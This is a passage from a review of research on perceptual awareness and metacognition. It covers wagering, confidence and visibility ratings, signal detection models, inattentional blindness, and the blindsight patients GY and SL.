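Anil Seth replied in *Post-decision wagering measures metacognitive content, not sensory consciousness* (2008) that a bet expresses a judgment about how reliable an answer is. The observer might bet high because the stripes looked clear, or because she had a strong hunch about the tilt but saw no stripes, and the experimenter would record the same bet. Seth's objection extends beyond betting. Persaud quotes him as holding that "no behavioral measure, subjective or objective, is up to the job". Persaud's group answered in *Commentary to Note by Seth* (2008) that experiments show what the bets measure. But experiments can only show whether bets agree with other behaviour, and Seth's objection applies to that behaviour too. If he is right, good betting on unseen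 stimuli is evidence of metacognition but does not settle the question of awareness. Bad betting does not settle it either, although Persaud's group took the bad betting of the blindsight patient GY as evidence that he was unaware.

Bets also depend on people's attitude to risk. At even odds, an observer who is right 60% of the time gains an average of 20 stakes per 100 bets, so she should always bet the maximum. If she is guessing, she breaks even on average whatever she bets. The small bet makes sense only for someone who dislikes losing more than she likes winning. Sandberg and colleagues cite a report that only 2 of more than 100 people followed the best strategy, even when the experimenters encouraged them to bet high.

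Dienes and Seth (2009), in *Gambling on the unconscious*, tested whether this matters in practice. They had 70 students memorize strings of letters that followed hidden rules, then judge whether new strings followed the same rules. After each judgment, 40 students bet one or two sweets and 30 said whether they were guessing or sure. The groups were about equally accurate (65% and 67%), and bets tracked accuracy no better than verbal reports did. But the bettors chose the cautious option 63% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Bettors who would pay less for a lottery ticket also appeared to have less insight into their own accuracy, while the other group showed no such link. Dienes and Seth suggest letting people choose between betting on their own answer and betting on a random draw, with nothing to lose either way. Students who chose the random draw still answered correctly more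 often than chance, which suggests they had knowledge they were unaware of.

### How one signal can imitate confidence without awareness

Suppose an observer's only information about the stripes is the internal evidence described in the last section, and her d′ is 1. She is "sure" of her answer when the evidence is more than 1 unit from the midpoint, but says she has "seen" the pattern only when the evidence is more than 2 units from it. The signal detection model gives these results for 1,000 flashes, with counts rounded.

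| Distance of the evidence from the midpoint | What she reports | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 unit | Unseen, unsure | 383 | 242 | 61% |
| 1 to 2 units | Unseen, sure | 242 | 61 | 80% |
| More than 2 units | Seen, sure | 67 | 6 | 92% |

A researcher studying perception without awareness discards the last row and analyses the roughly 927 flashes that the participant called unseen. The participant was right on 67% of them, well above chance, and was sure of 39% of her correct answers but only 20% of her wrong ones. She seems able to monitor her accuracy about patterns she never saw, and repeating the experiment with more people like her will give a highly significant result.

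But this result depends on her having a higher threshold for "seen" than for "sure". If she lowered her threshold for "seen" to 1 unit, she would be unsure about every unseen flash, and the apparent dissociation would disappear. A better measure of metacognitive sensitivity, meta-d′, doesn't help because it corrects for her threshold for "sure", not her threshold for "seen", which determines which flashes enter the analysis.

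The example does not show that she was aware of the flashes in the middle row. Her experience may begin at 2 units, in which case the dissociation is real. We cannot tell from the counts, because they would be the same whether or not she was aware of those flashes.

### Whether visibility and confidence differ in more than threshold

Researchers can test whether reports of visibility and confidence behave like two thresholds on one signal. Rausch and Zehetleitner (2016), in *Visibility Is Not Equivalent to Confidence*, showed 20 people a small patch of horizontal or vertical stripes for a fifth of a second, at six levels of contrast. After each answer, participants used a joystick to rate, on separate scales, how clearly they had seen the stripes and how sure they were of being right. Half the group rated visibility first and half rated confidence first.

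Their standards were stricter for visibility than for confidence. At the highest contrast, they were right on 98% of trials, and on average rated their confidence at 92% of the scale but visibility at only 73%. When they rated confidence in the bottom quarter of the scale, they also rated visibility there on 96% of trials. When they rated visibility in the bottom quarter, they rated confidence that low on only 62% of trials. On the rest, they had some confidence about stripes they said they had barely seen or not seen at all. According to *Modelling visibility judgments using models of decision confidence* (2021), most observers in a series of such experiments reported confidence at stimulation levels at which they did not yet report seeing anything.

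Two thresholds on one signal would explain all of that, but not why confidence predicted accuracy much better than visibility did. Rausch and Zehetleitner calculated a version of meta-d′ from each scale and got 1.2 for confidence and 0.5 for visibility. Moving a threshold should leave meta-d′ roughly unchanged. A single signal could still explain the difference if people read it more carelessly when they rate visibility, because carelessness lowers meta-d′.

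The wrong answers are harder to explain this way. People who got the direction wrong rated high-contrast stripes as more visible than low-contrast ones. If visibility ratings came from the signal in the one-signal model, these people should have rated high-contrast stripes as less visible, because in that model errors come with weaker evidence when the stimulus is stronger. With a d′ of 1, the evidence is more than 1 unit from the midpoint on 22% of errors, but with a d′ of 2 this falls to 14%. On wrong answers, the correlation with contrast was 0.20 for visibility but only 0.05 for confidence. Support for this difference was modest, with a Bayes factor of about 4, meaning that the data were about four times as likely if the difference was real as if there was none. Visibility ratings therefore seem to reflect something besides the evidence for the answer, such as how strongly the patch stood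 out, which would not reveal which way the stripes ran.

Rausch and Zehetleitner suggest that people can be partially aware of a stimulus. Someone who makes out the direction of the stripes but little else can be confident without having a clear image, and someone who sees a patch of contrast but not its direction can report an image without being confident. On this account the two reports really differ, but someone who is confident without having a clear image is still partly aware of the stimulus.

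Their results conflict with the finding of Sandberg and colleagues that visibility predicted accuracy better than confidence did. Differences in wording may explain the conflict. Rausch and Zehetleitner asked only how clear the stripes were, and they point out that the Perceptual Awareness Scale also covers a vague feeling that something was there, so it may capture some of what a confidence rating would. Participants may also ignore the wording. *Deflating inflation* (2019) notes that visibility and confidence ratings usually correlate, and that in some experiments people may be making the same judgment for both.

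Confidence reports are also subject to bias. In *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience*, people judged whether a line was longer or shorter than a reference line and rated their confidence as high or low. On other trials they reproduced the line's length with a mouse, which measured how long it looked to them. The experimenters tried to bias the answers in three ways: with the arrowheads of the Müller-Lyer illusion, with a fivefold penalty for one kind of mistake, and by making long or short lines three times as common. All three changed people's confidence, although the experimenters' earlier work had found that only the illusion changed how long the lines looked. A penalty can therefore change how confident people say they are without changing how the line looks to them, which is a reason not to use confidence as a stand-in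 for experience.

### Relative blindsight

The trap in the one-signal example depends on taking "unseen" to mean a complete lack of awareness. In 2006 Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham made a comparison that doesn't need this assumption. They flashed a square or a diamond, then a masking shape, and varied the delay before the mask. At two of the delays, people were equally good at telling squares from diamonds, but they reported seeing the target less often at the shorter one. Lau and Passingham called this relative blindsight.

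*Who's afraid of response bias?* (Peters, Ro and Lau, 2016) explains its appeal. The experimenters mixed the two delays at random in the same session, so a participant's general reluctance to say "seen" would affect both equally. Performance was also equal at the two delays, so it could not explain the greater awareness at one of them.

Tarryn Balsdon and Paul Azzopardi repeated the experiment in 2015 and concluded that response bias could account for the effect. They asked observers to rate their confidence from 1 to 4. When they counted ratings above 2 as "seen", they again found equal performance but different awareness at the two easiest delays. When they counted ratings above 1 as "seen", the difference disappeared. It also disappeared when they measured performance with a task in which both shapes appear on every trial and the observer reports their arrangement, which reduces the influence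 of a preference for one answer. When they used bias-free measures of both performance and awareness, they found no relative blindsight.

Peters and colleagues reply that an effect can depend on a threshold and still be real. In their example, more Americans than Hong Kong residents weigh over 200 pounds, but a researcher who defined "overweight" as over 50 pounds would find no difference, because nearly everyone would qualify. The same can happen in the signal detection model. Two conditions can both have a d′ of 1 even though the signal and the noise are both 1.5 times as large in the second. An observer who says "seen" whenever the evidence is more than 2 units from the midpoint will say it on 7% of flashes in the first condition and 24% in the second. If she lowers the threshold to 0.1 units, the figures become 93% and 95%, although the conditions differ as much as before.

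This answers the objection about the lenient threshold. Peters and colleagues also cite later experiments that measured performance with d′ and still found relative blindsight, so a simple preference for "square" or "diamond" is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But they concede that the original study did not monitor the timing of its stimuli carefully, and that Lau's laboratory has dropped the method because the effect is small. Other critics had argued that people might rely on different visual cues at the two delays. Even a reliable difference in "seen" reports would not show whether the flashes looked different. In the example, larger signals and larger noise might make the stripes more vivid, or might only push more flashes past the observer's threshold for using a certain word.

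A similar dispute concerns magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex. In 2005 Boyer, Harrison and Ro reported that after a magnetic pulse to the back of the head, people could identify the colour or orientation of targets they said they had not seen. In 2013 Lloyd, Abrahamyan and Harris added trials without a target, which let them calculate d′ for detection as well as for discrimination. The pulse lowered both by similar amounts, as expected if it simply made vision worse. Peters and colleagues think this test was weak, because Lloyd's group used stimuli so faint that performance had little room to fall, and probably used weaker stimulation.

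### The two-interval confidence task

In *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, Megan Peters and Lau had participants bet on their answers instead of reporting whether they had "seen" the target. Each trial had two intervals, both filled with flickering masks. One contained tilted stripes and the other contained no target. Participants reported a tilt for both intervals and chose which answer to bet on. The answer about the interval without a target could only be a guess, so a person with any insight should prefer to bet on the other one. Choosing between two answers also means that participants don't have to decide how confident they must be to count as "sure".

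If perception were unconscious, a participant might judge the tilt correctly 60% of the time but bet on the interval containing the stripes only half the time, because answering about real stripes felt the same as answering about nothing. Nine people did 2,600 trials each, at contrasts that took them from guessing to perfect accuracy, and three returned for a second version with feedback. This pattern did not appear, because as soon as people could judge the tilt better than chance, they also bet on the correct interval better than chance.

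When participants identified the tilt correctly 75% of the time, they bet on the interval containing the stripes about 69% of the time. Peters and Lau showed that an ideal observer would do the same, so the gap need not reflect a loss of awareness. The bet is subject to noise from both intervals, rather than from one as in the tilt judgment, so the blank interval sometimes produces more convincing evidence by chance.

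When Peters and Lau added noise to the ideal observer's bets, to imitate someone with less insight, the model fitted the participants' choices only slightly less well. The average share of variance it explained fell from 0.565 without added noise to 0.563 with a little and 0.539 with the most they tried, and three of the twelve data sets fitted slightly better with a little noise. The published reviews praised the method but pointed out that the conclusion depends entirely on how people bet when their accuracy is barely above 50%. The reviewers also asked for more participants than the three in the first draft. Nine people with thousands of trials each can rule out a large failure of insight near 50% accuracy, but hardly a slight one, which limits how strongly these data count against unconscious perception.

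Jimenez and colleagues report a different criticism, which they call the criterion content fallacy. A participant may bet on an interval because she noticed something in it, while the information about its tilt remains unconscious. Peters and Lau had partly anticipated this. If participants had only detected the stripes, they should have bet on the interval containing them more often as the contrast rose, even when they got the tilt wrong. But when they got the tilt wrong, they chose that interval only about half the time, even as the contrast rose. Their bets therefore reflected information about the tilt, though this does not prove that they experienced it. Newer versions of the task put a stimulus in both intervals but the relevant feature in only one, so noticing that something was there no longer helps.

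Peters and Lau also ran a control experiment in which people chose the more *visible* interval instead of the better answer, and the results were much the same. This is some evidence that confidence and visibility appear together in healthy people, but people can choose the more visible of two intervals without either being visible. Someone with only a hunch about where the stripes were would choose the same interval.

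### Stimuli that people deny noticing

In experiments on inattentional blindness, people who are busy with one task fail to report something obvious, most famously a person in a gorilla suit walking through a basketball game. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) asked whether such people are really unaware of what they fail to report. It described five online experiments with about 25,000 participants, each of whom had only one surprise trial.

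In the first experiment, people judged which arm of a cross was longer, and on the fourth trial a red line appeared at one side of the display. Of the 374 people in the analysis, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual. Nartker and colleagues then told them about the line and asked which side it had been on, and 64% of the 107 chose correctly. Perhaps most of them had a little information, or perhaps about 27% knew the side and the rest guessed. Each person answered only once, so the data are consistent with both explanations. The researchers treated the whole group as one "super subject" and calculated a d′ of 0.51.

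Later experiments included people who were shown no extra object, which made it possible to measure the criterion for saying "I noticed something". In the last experiment, a coloured shape crossed the screen for five seconds while people counted bouncing squares. Of the people shown the shape, 71% said they had noticed something, as did 7% of those not shown it. This gives a d′ of about 2. With a neutral criterion, the same d′ would have produced 84% and 16%, so people were reluctant to say yes. Nartker and colleagues suggest that they may have doubted that what they saw counted as unusual, feared having to identify it, or worried about seeming not to have done the counting task. Those who denied noticing the shape could not say which side it had been on, but they reported its colour and form slightly better than chance. The d′ values were 0.12 and 0.23, and an unbiased observer with a d′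 of 0.12 would be right about 52% of the time.

In the third experiment, people who said they had noticed nothing reported how confident they were in that answer. Even the 204 who were highly confident located the line better than chance, with a d′ of 0.34, and those who were less confident did better. So awareness may be graded rather than all-or-nothing.

Nartker and colleagues tentatively conclude that people in these experiments have some conscious vision of what they deny noticing. They take a deliberate judgment about a feature of a stimulus as evidence of conscious perception unless there is good reason not to. They admit that someone who accepts the usual view of blindsight could read the same data as unconscious perception. Their finding that people are reluctant to say yes makes under-reporting likely, but it can't show that everyone below the threshold experienced something, or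 that any one person could tell a good guess from a bad one. Testing the second claim would take many answers from each person.

### The dispute over definition

Part of the disagreement is about what "aware" means. In 1995, Zoltan Dienes and colleagues proposed two tests for unconscious knowledge that researchers still use. Knowledge is unconscious by the guessing criterion if people perform above chance when they say they are guessing. It is unconscious by the zero-correlation criterion if their confidence is unrelated to their accuracy, and any positive relation shows that some of the knowledge is conscious.

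The zero-correlation criterion rules out metacognitive sensitivity without awareness, whatever the data. In the one-signal example, the observer's answers about "unseen" flashes were more often sure when she was right than when she was wrong, so by this criterion she was at least partly aware of the information she used. A researcher who relies on her visibility reports would conclude from the same 927 flashes that she was unaware and had unconscious metacognition.

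The definition also affects how researchers interpret poor metacognition. In *How Awareness Changes the Relative Weights of Evidence During Human Decision-Making* (2011), 16 people judged arrows and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. With weak masking, they were on average 1.07 points more confident when right than when wrong, but with strong masking the difference was only 0.05. The paper treats this as confirmation that strong masking greatly reduced awareness. That is reasonable if awareness and metacognition always go together, but a person who consciously saw the arrows and had poor insight into her answers would produce the same ratings.

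Peters and Lau define even an accurate non-visual hunch as conscious, and they regard the issue as largely one of terminology. They point out that having such a hunch is very different from having no insight at all. This is true, but the difference is in what the person knows about her answer. Their definition gives us no way to ask the separate question of whether she had any experience of the stripes.

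It helps to specify what the person is supposed to be aware of. Rausch and Zehetleitner suggest that someone who is confident without seeing may consciously feel that she is right, or that she knows the answer, without any visual experience. If so, she has metacognition without *visual* awareness, but she is still conscious of something that matters to her judgment, so her case doesn't refute the broader claim that monitoring requires some kind of experience. Refuting that claim would require accurate confidence judgments with no accompanying feeling, and neither a visibility scale nor a bet can establish that the feeling is absent. Experiments on masked digits, in which people detect their own errors about digits they say they did not see, can at most support the narrower conclusion that metacognition can occur without visual awareness.

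## Blindsight: what patients know about their own accuracy

Most of what psychologists know about confidence in blindsight comes from one man, GY. When he was eight, a road accident caused bleeding that destroyed nearly all of the primary visual cortex on the left side of his brain. He is blind to the right of where he is looking, except for the nearest few degrees. Yet he can tell which way something moved in his blind field, in some conditions with almost no mistakes. The philosopher Ian Phillips (2021), in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, points out that GY has taken part in such experiments since early adulthood and reads the papers about himself. He is therefore a very practised observer and may know what the experimenters expect.

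### "Yes" and "no" against forced choices

Clinicians map a blind field by asking the patient to respond whenever he sees a light. Experimenters who study blindsight usually make him choose between two answers instead. Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey tested whether this difference could fully explain blindsight. In their yes/no task, the patient GY said whether a pattern had appeared. In their forced-choice task, a pattern appeared in one of two time intervals and he said which. A "yes" depends on his criterion, which is how much evidence he needs before he says he saw something. In the forced-choice task, he only has to pick the interval with the stronger evidence, even if he would have said "no" to both.

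Azzopardi and Cowey reported in *Blindsight and visual awareness* (1998) that GY's criterion differed significantly between the yes/no and forced-choice tasks. By Phillips's account, it was about 1.87 standard deviations above the neutral midpoint in the yes/no task, which is very strict, and close to neutral in the forced-choice task. Suppose GY's d′ was 1. With that strict criterion he would say "yes" to 9% of the patterns and 1% of the blanks, so 54% of his answers would be right, barely better than guessing. With the same evidence, he would pick the correct interval 76% of the time in the forced-choice task. He could therefore seem blind to a clinician and show blindsight in an experiment only because the tasks differed.

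This explanation was sufficient for moving patterns. The forced-choice task gives GY two intervals to compare, so the standard model predicts that his d′ will be √2, or about 1.4, times his yes/no d′. Once Azzopardi and Cowey allowed for this, the two measurements agreed. For stationary patterns, the same researchers had found in 1997 that GY was more sensitive in forced choice than his yes/no answers predicted, unlike people with normal sight. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found a similar gap in two monkeys that had damage to the primary visual cortex on one side and answered by moving their eyes. A strict but steady criterion can't produce such a gap, because d′ already allows for it. Some information about stationary patterns therefore helped GY choose an interval without helping him say whether anything was there.

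### GY's confidence and his bets

These experiments measured what GY could detect, not how well he could judge his own answers. Sahraie, Weiskrantz and Barbur came closer to measuring that in *Awareness and confidence ratings in motion perception without geniculo-striate projection* (1998). GY reported the direction of a moving stimulus and then rated his awareness, his confidence or both on a six-point scale. Both ratings rose with the speed of the stimulus, so the result doesn't show that his confidence remained accurate where his awareness failed. But the ratings were not equivalent, so GY evidently treated awareness and confidence as different questions. The six-point awareness scale also gave much the same results as a yes-or-no question, which suggests that the yes-or-no question was probably not missing many faint experiences in his case.

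In 2007 Persaud, McLeod and Cowey had the blindsight patient GY bet on his answers. According to Scientific American's *Betting on Consciousness*, he correctly judged whether a faint grating was present on 70% of trials, but he bet high on only 48% of his correct answers. He bet high when he was aware of the stimulus. Persaud's group concluded that he did not know he was right.

The 48% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It shows that GY was cautious, but Schurger and Sher objected in 2008 that he may have bet low because he disliked losing money rather than because he was unaware. Determining whether he knew which answers were right also requires knowing how often he bet high when he was wrong.

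The same study included two tasks that did not involve blindsight, and betting rates for both correct and wrong answers are available for one of them. In that task, which involved the hidden rules behind letter strings, like the one Dienes and Seth used, people were right 81% of the time and bet high on 45% of their correct answers and 32% of their wrong ones. Their bets tracked their accuracy a little, since about 86% of the answers they bet high on were right, compared with 78% of the others. But they had far less insight than their accuracy would have allowed. On the standard signal detection model, an ideal observer with the same accuracy who bet high on 45% of correct answers would bet high on only about 9% of wrong ones.

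The other task was a card game, the Iowa gambling task, with two decks that pay out over time and two that lose money. Players came to favour the good decks but usually turned over at least 30 cards from them before they bet heavily. When the experimenters stopped every ten cards to ask what the players knew, this delay disappeared. Asking people about their knowledge can evidently change how they bet on it, which complicates any study that collects reports and bets together.

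Persaud and a larger group tested GY again in *Awareness-related activity in prefrontal and parietal cortices in blindsight* (2011). They showed him faint stimuli in his sighted field and high-contrast ones in his blind field, so that he discriminated both equally well. Michel and Lau give the figures for awareness and betting in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* (2021).

| | Sighted field | Blind field |
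|---|---|---|
| Contrast of the stimuli | Low | High |
| Accuracy | Matched | Matched |
| Trials on which GY reported awareness | 43% | 3% |
| High bets | As frequent as in the blind field | As frequent as in the sighted field |
| How well bets tracked accuracy | Better | Worse |

This experiment is better than the 2007 one for judging insight. Michel and Lau argue that GY can't have been more afraid of losing money in one field than in the other, since he bet high equally often in both. In the simple signal detection model, equal accuracy and equal willingness to bet should also produce equally informative bets. GY's bets were less informative in the blind field, so some information was lost between the evidence and the bet.

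People usually cite this experiment for the fall in reported awareness from 43% to 3%, but the fall in the quality of GY's bets is just as important here. His awareness and his trial-by-trial insight fell together. He would have been an excellent example of monitoring without awareness if he had bet as well on the blind side as on the sighted side. His general confidence survived, and he seems to have known that he does well on such tasks, as a man with decades of practice might, without knowing so well whether he had just got one right. Blindsight therefore separates performance from awareness much more clearly than it separates monitoring from awareness.

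GY may have had some insight into his accuracy in the blind field. Michel and Lau come close to denying this when they write that he could not assess his performance from trial to trial, but the result they describe is that his bets tracked accuracy less well. Phillips reports that Maniscalco and Lau (2012) took his insight in the blind field to be above chance. If so, some monitoring remained when reported awareness had almost gone, since the 3% of trials on which he reported awareness could account for only a little of it. This is a modest effect in one man, and the one-signal account with separate thresholds for "sure" and "aware" would also predict it.

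### Feelings without discrimination

Weiskrantz divided blindsight into two types. In type 1 the patient reports no awareness of any kind, and in type 2 he has a feeling that something happened but denies seeing it. The same patient can show both types on different occasions, as GY has. He has compared a moving stimulus in his blind field to "a black shadow moving on a black background", and another time to a mouse under a blanket. In one experiment he judged flickering stripes very well and with great confidence. When the experimenters asked why he was so confident, he said that he had imagined the flicker but hadn't actually seen it.

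In cases like these, GY was both accurate and confident, and only his description of his experience was unusual. The opposite dissociation, awareness without insight, would occur in someone who reports awareness but can't tell her right answers from her wrong ones. SL, a patient whose left primary visual cortex was completely destroyed by a stroke, seems to be a candidate. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, showed her patterns in the blind field for 72 milliseconds and had her report one feature at a time, such as whether stripes were vertical or horizontal. In the first experiment, she then said whether she had perceived the feature or guessed it. In the second, she rated the clarity of her visual experience on the four-step Perceptual Awareness Scale. The table gives her results for the same easily distinguished stimuli in both experiments. An asterisk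 marks scores significantly better than the 50% expected by chance.

| Feature | Experiment 1: called a guess | Correct when "guessing" | Experiment 2: some visual experience | Correct with no experience | Correct with a brief glimpse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 99% | 57%* | 61% | 55% | 53% |
| Colour | 99% | 60%* | 58% | 50% | 51% |
| Contrast | 56% | 61%* | 99% | Too few trials | 66%* |
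| Direction of drifting stripes | 98% | 53% | 40% | 53% | 48% |
| Direction of a moving bar | 90% | 55%* | 67% | 47% | 51% |

The first experiment looks like type 1 blindsight, since SL did better than chance on four features while saying she had guessed. Mazzi and colleagues conclude that the finer scale in the second experiment revealed degraded conscious vision. Their conclusion is convincing for the contrast feature, because she nearly always reported some experience of it, and her accuracy rose from 66% when she reported a brief glimpse to 77% when she reported an almost clear image.

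The argument doesn't work as well for the other features. If faint experiences had produced SL's good guesses in the first experiment, she should have done better in the second on trials with a glimpse than on trials without one, but her accuracy fell to chance on both. For orientation, the smaller sample may partly explain the change. She was right on 57% of about 316 trials in the first experiment and 55% of about 126 in the second, and the second sample could easily miss a real effect of that size. The questions also differed between the experiments, and SL could truthfully say both that she guessed the tilt of some stripes and that she had a glimpse of them.

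Michel and Lau use the same data to argue against the degraded-vision view, saying that SL was at chance in four of the five tasks yet reported awareness more than half the time. The figure was about 40% for drifting stripes, but their main point holds. They infer that her reports often had nothing to do with the features she was judging, though not that the reports were random. Mazzi and colleagues included blank trials, and SL reported no experience on 70% to 99% of them, depending on the feature. In the orientation task, her reported glimpses distinguished stripes from blanks with a d′ of about 2.5, even though she could not tell which way the stripes were tilted.

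SL's case therefore isn't clear evidence of awareness with poor self-monitoring. She glimpsed that a stimulus was present, and was accurate about that, but her answers were about its features. Insight isn't possible when answers are pure guesses, so her results can't show whether her monitoring was good or bad.

In 2019 Clémentine Garric and colleagues showed an X, an O or nothing to eight people who were blind in half of their visual field. In one task the patients said whether anything had appeared, and in another they said which letter it was. Each time, they also gave a rating on a scale that included "I felt something". Four of them gave higher ratings when a letter was there than when it wasn't, but could not tell the letters apart. Three of those four were also at chance when saying whether anything was there, according to *The Relation Between Subjective and Objective Measures of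 Visual Awareness* (2024). Garric's group named this pattern "blindsense".

Phillips (2020), in *Making sense of blindsense*, finds it unsurprising that a person can detect two letters but not tell them apart. He finds it much odder that someone could distinguish letters from blanks when giving ratings but not when answering yes or no, and he uses the raw data to explain this. Two of the patients never said "yes" on a blank trial. One of them never said "yes" to a letter either, and the other did so once. d′ cannot be calculated from rates of zero, so the values reported for these two patients depend on a statistical correction. They may have had some sensitivity but an extremely strict standard for saying "yes", which they could avoid by using the intermediate ratings. A third patient named the letters wrongly more often than chance, which is hard to do without any information. Phillips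 suggests that the X and the O gave him different impressions and that he attached the wrong letter to each. Giving him feedback would quickly test this.

Phillips also disputes the classification of the only patient whom Garric's group classed as having type 1 blindsight. On more than half of the trials with a letter, she said either that she felt something or that she wasn't sure whether she had seen anything. She answered "not sure" on 40% of the trials she got right and 17% of those she got wrong, so her reports tracked her accuracy. But Phillips gets this result by excluding her "felt something" answers, arguing that a feeling isn't a halfway point between seeing nothing and seeing something. Garric's group included those answers and found no correlation between her reports and her accuracy.

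Derrien, Garric and colleagues accept that blindsense needs further confirmation. They defend the wording of the scale because patients in the clinic constantly talk about "feeling" things on the blind side. They suggest that the brain's attention system still registers that something is present and passes this on without any visual detail.

### A criterion from before the injury

In 2012, Ko and Lau proposed that blindsight patients rarely say they see, despite having useful visual information, because the brain still uses a criterion it learned before the injury.

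Before the injury, the evidence on a blank trial varies around 0, and a clearly visible pattern produces evidence around 4.7, measured in standard deviations. The best criterion is halfway between them, at about 2.4, where the person is right about 99% of the time. The injury weakens the signals, so the same pattern now produces evidence around 1 and the best criterion falls to 0.5. If the brain keeps the old criterion, only about 9% of patterns exceed it and the person says he sees almost nothing, although he could still choose the correct interval 76% of the time. The old criterion is 1.87 above the new midpoint, the same as the value Azzopardi and Cowey measured in GY. The 4.7 was chosen to produce this match, but any large loss of signal has the same kind of effect.

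Ko and Lau also had to explain why the brain doesn't correct the mistake over the years. They simulated an observer who adjusts the criterion by a simple learning rule. The observer found a good new criterion after a gradual loss of signal, but after a sudden loss the criterion kept shifting. This would explain GY's results with stationary patterns. If a criterion varies from trial to trial by as much as the evidence does, a true d′ of 1 is measured as 0.71 in a yes/no task. Forced choice avoids this problem because comparing two intervals doesn't require a criterion.

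Shifting thresholds should also make confidence a worse guide to accuracy, so the model can explain why awareness and insight decline together. Derrien and colleagues read the model as placing the fault in the metacognitive system as well as in vision. The model explains GY's high bets less well. If his threshold for "sure" also dated from before the accident, he should seldom have been sure of anything in his blind field, but in 2011 he bet high there as often as in his sighted field. Ko and Lau could reply that his bets reflected what he had learned about his success rate over the years.

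Phillips has technical doubts about the model. He argues that weaker signals can be distinguished from stronger noise only if the scale represents raw activity in the brain, not if it represents how likely it is that a stimulus is present. He also wants an independent reason to accept the learning rule. But he considers the model compatible with his own view that patients consciously see more than they report, whereas Lau uses it to defend the view that they do not. Both accept the signal detection account of blindsight but disagree about what the criterion controls.

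### Phillips against Michel and Lau

Phillips argues that the criterion controls only what patients say, and that they have conscious vision in the blind field but usually don't call it seeing because it is so poor and unlike ordinary sight. He cites an experiment by Stoerig and Barth in which GY had to press a key when he saw a bright spot. GY pressed almost only for spots at the edge of the blind area. When he was asked instead to press if he was *aware* of something, he responded to the same spots across large parts of his blind field.

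Michel and Lau allow that patients sometimes have some awareness, but doubt that it explains what the patients can do. For example, a stimulus might trigger a small eye movement, and a patient could learn that feeling this movement means something has appeared. He could then report being "aware", but the feeling wouldn't let him tell whether the stimulus was red or green.

Phillips has a good answer on colour, at least. Alexander and Cowey found that GY could name a patch as red or green almost perfectly when it appeared suddenly, but not at all when the experimenters uncovered it slowly. With red and blue he scored 92%, but only 48% if he opened his eyes after the patch had appeared. He said that red gave him a stronger feeling than green did, and that difference is enough for him to choose between two names even though he apparently wasn't seeing colour. This explanation is harder to extend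 to every task. Michel and Lau cite reports that the earlier patient DB sometimes did better under conditions that removed any experience he acknowledged, which would be strange if his performance depended on such feelings.

They disagree more sharply about the experiment with matched performance. Phillips objects that two people can do equally well by different means, as when a colour-blind driver recognizes a red traffic light by its position. If the two halves of GY's visual field give him different kinds of experience, he could use a strict criterion for reporting one and a relaxed criterion for the other, even though he is equally accurate in both. Michel and Lau reply that, in experiments, ordinary observers have been poor at keeping separate criteria for different places and slow to change them. They also point out that even within the blind field, GY's reports of awareness change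 with the contrast, speed or position of the stimulus in ways that his performance does not match.

They add that boredom or a wish to please the experimenters should have affected GY's bets as well as his reports. This is a fair argument against the idea that he was generally reluctant to commit himself. It is a weaker argument against the idea that he was reluctant to use the word "aware" for a strange sort of experience, because he could bet on his answer without deciding what to call the experience behind it.

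In *Blindsight Is Unconscious Perception*, Brogaard and Gatzia also disagree with Phillips. They argue that worries about bias don't arise with forced-choice tasks, which measure sensitivity separately from the criterion. But Phillips accepts the forced-choice scores. The possible bias is in the reports of awareness that researchers compare with these scores, and measuring performance better can't remove it.

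A 2008 experiment by Persaud and Cowey seemed to avoid reports altogether. They told GY to name the location where a grating had *not* appeared. In his blind field, at high contrast, he wrongly chose the grating's real location 62% of the time, almost as often as when he was told to choose it (64%). They took this as proof that the information was unconscious, since he would otherwise have used it to avoid the grating. Phillips suggests that GY picked the location with the stronger evidence, as usual, and switched to the other only when he was satisfied that he had seen the grating. With a very strict criterion for seeing, he would hardly ever switch. This explanation is plausible, and it shows how a criterion can affect a task in which nobody asks about awareness.

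Phillips attributes GY's lower yes/no scores for stationary patterns to a criterion that shifted from trial to trial, as Azzopardi and Cowey had themselves suggested. He proposes that people keep a criterion steady by drawing on past experience of similar stimuli, and that GY has little to draw on because he doesn't use his blind field in everyday life. Michel and Lau ask why his criterion was then steady for moving stimuli. They think it is because he was sometimes conscious of motion and could use that experience as a reference point. Phillips could reply that GY relies on motion in his blind field more than on stationary patterns, but Michel and Lau note that there is no evidence he does. They have the stronger argument here, although their own explanation is also a conjecture. Phillips adds that the √2 rule linking the two tasks sometimes fails in people with normal sight. Michel and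 Lau answer that Azzopardi and Cowey measured detection carefully enough to avoid the usual errors, and that the rule held in GY's sighted field.

Their deepest disagreement is about whether a criterion can be part of perception itself. Michel and Lau propose both a response criterion, which determines what a person says, and a perceptual criterion, which determines whether activity in the visual system produces an experience. They argue that cells that respond to elephants are occasionally active when no elephant is present, and nobody has a faint experience of an elephant as a result. They cite experiments in which illusions, or direct stimulation of the visual cortex in mice, shifted the measured criterion with little effect on sensitivity. On this view, patients with blindsight have a perceptual criterion that is far too high, and instructions or encouragement may lower their response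 criterion but don't change what they experience.

Phillips replies that one criterion is simpler than two, and that patients report more awareness when the instructions or the available answers change, as one would expect if the criterion concerns reporting. Michel and Lau ask what result could ever show that awareness differs between two conditions with equal sensitivity if every criterion effect is by definition only about responses. Phillips has no obvious answer. But Michel and Lau are in a similar position, because they can always attribute an increase in reported awareness under new instructions to a change in the response criterion alone.

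Blindsight is not a good example of intact monitoring without awareness, whether Phillips or Michel and Lau are right. On Phillips's account, GY was conscious of the stimuli when he bet on whether he had detected them, so he did not lack awareness. On Michel and Lau's account, he was unaware of them, but his bets were a poorer guide to his accuracy than in his sighted field. The remaining evidence for a dissociation is whatever insight he retained in the blind field, which researchers have never measured precisely.

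### Confidence after visual retraining

Michel and Lau also note that people who use devices that turn images into sounds or touches learn to exploit very unfamiliar experiences. If blindsight were only unfamiliar vision, they argue, GY should have learned to monitor it after so many years. Since he didn't, they conclude that blindsight gives him little experience to monitor. Other patients might help to test this argument.

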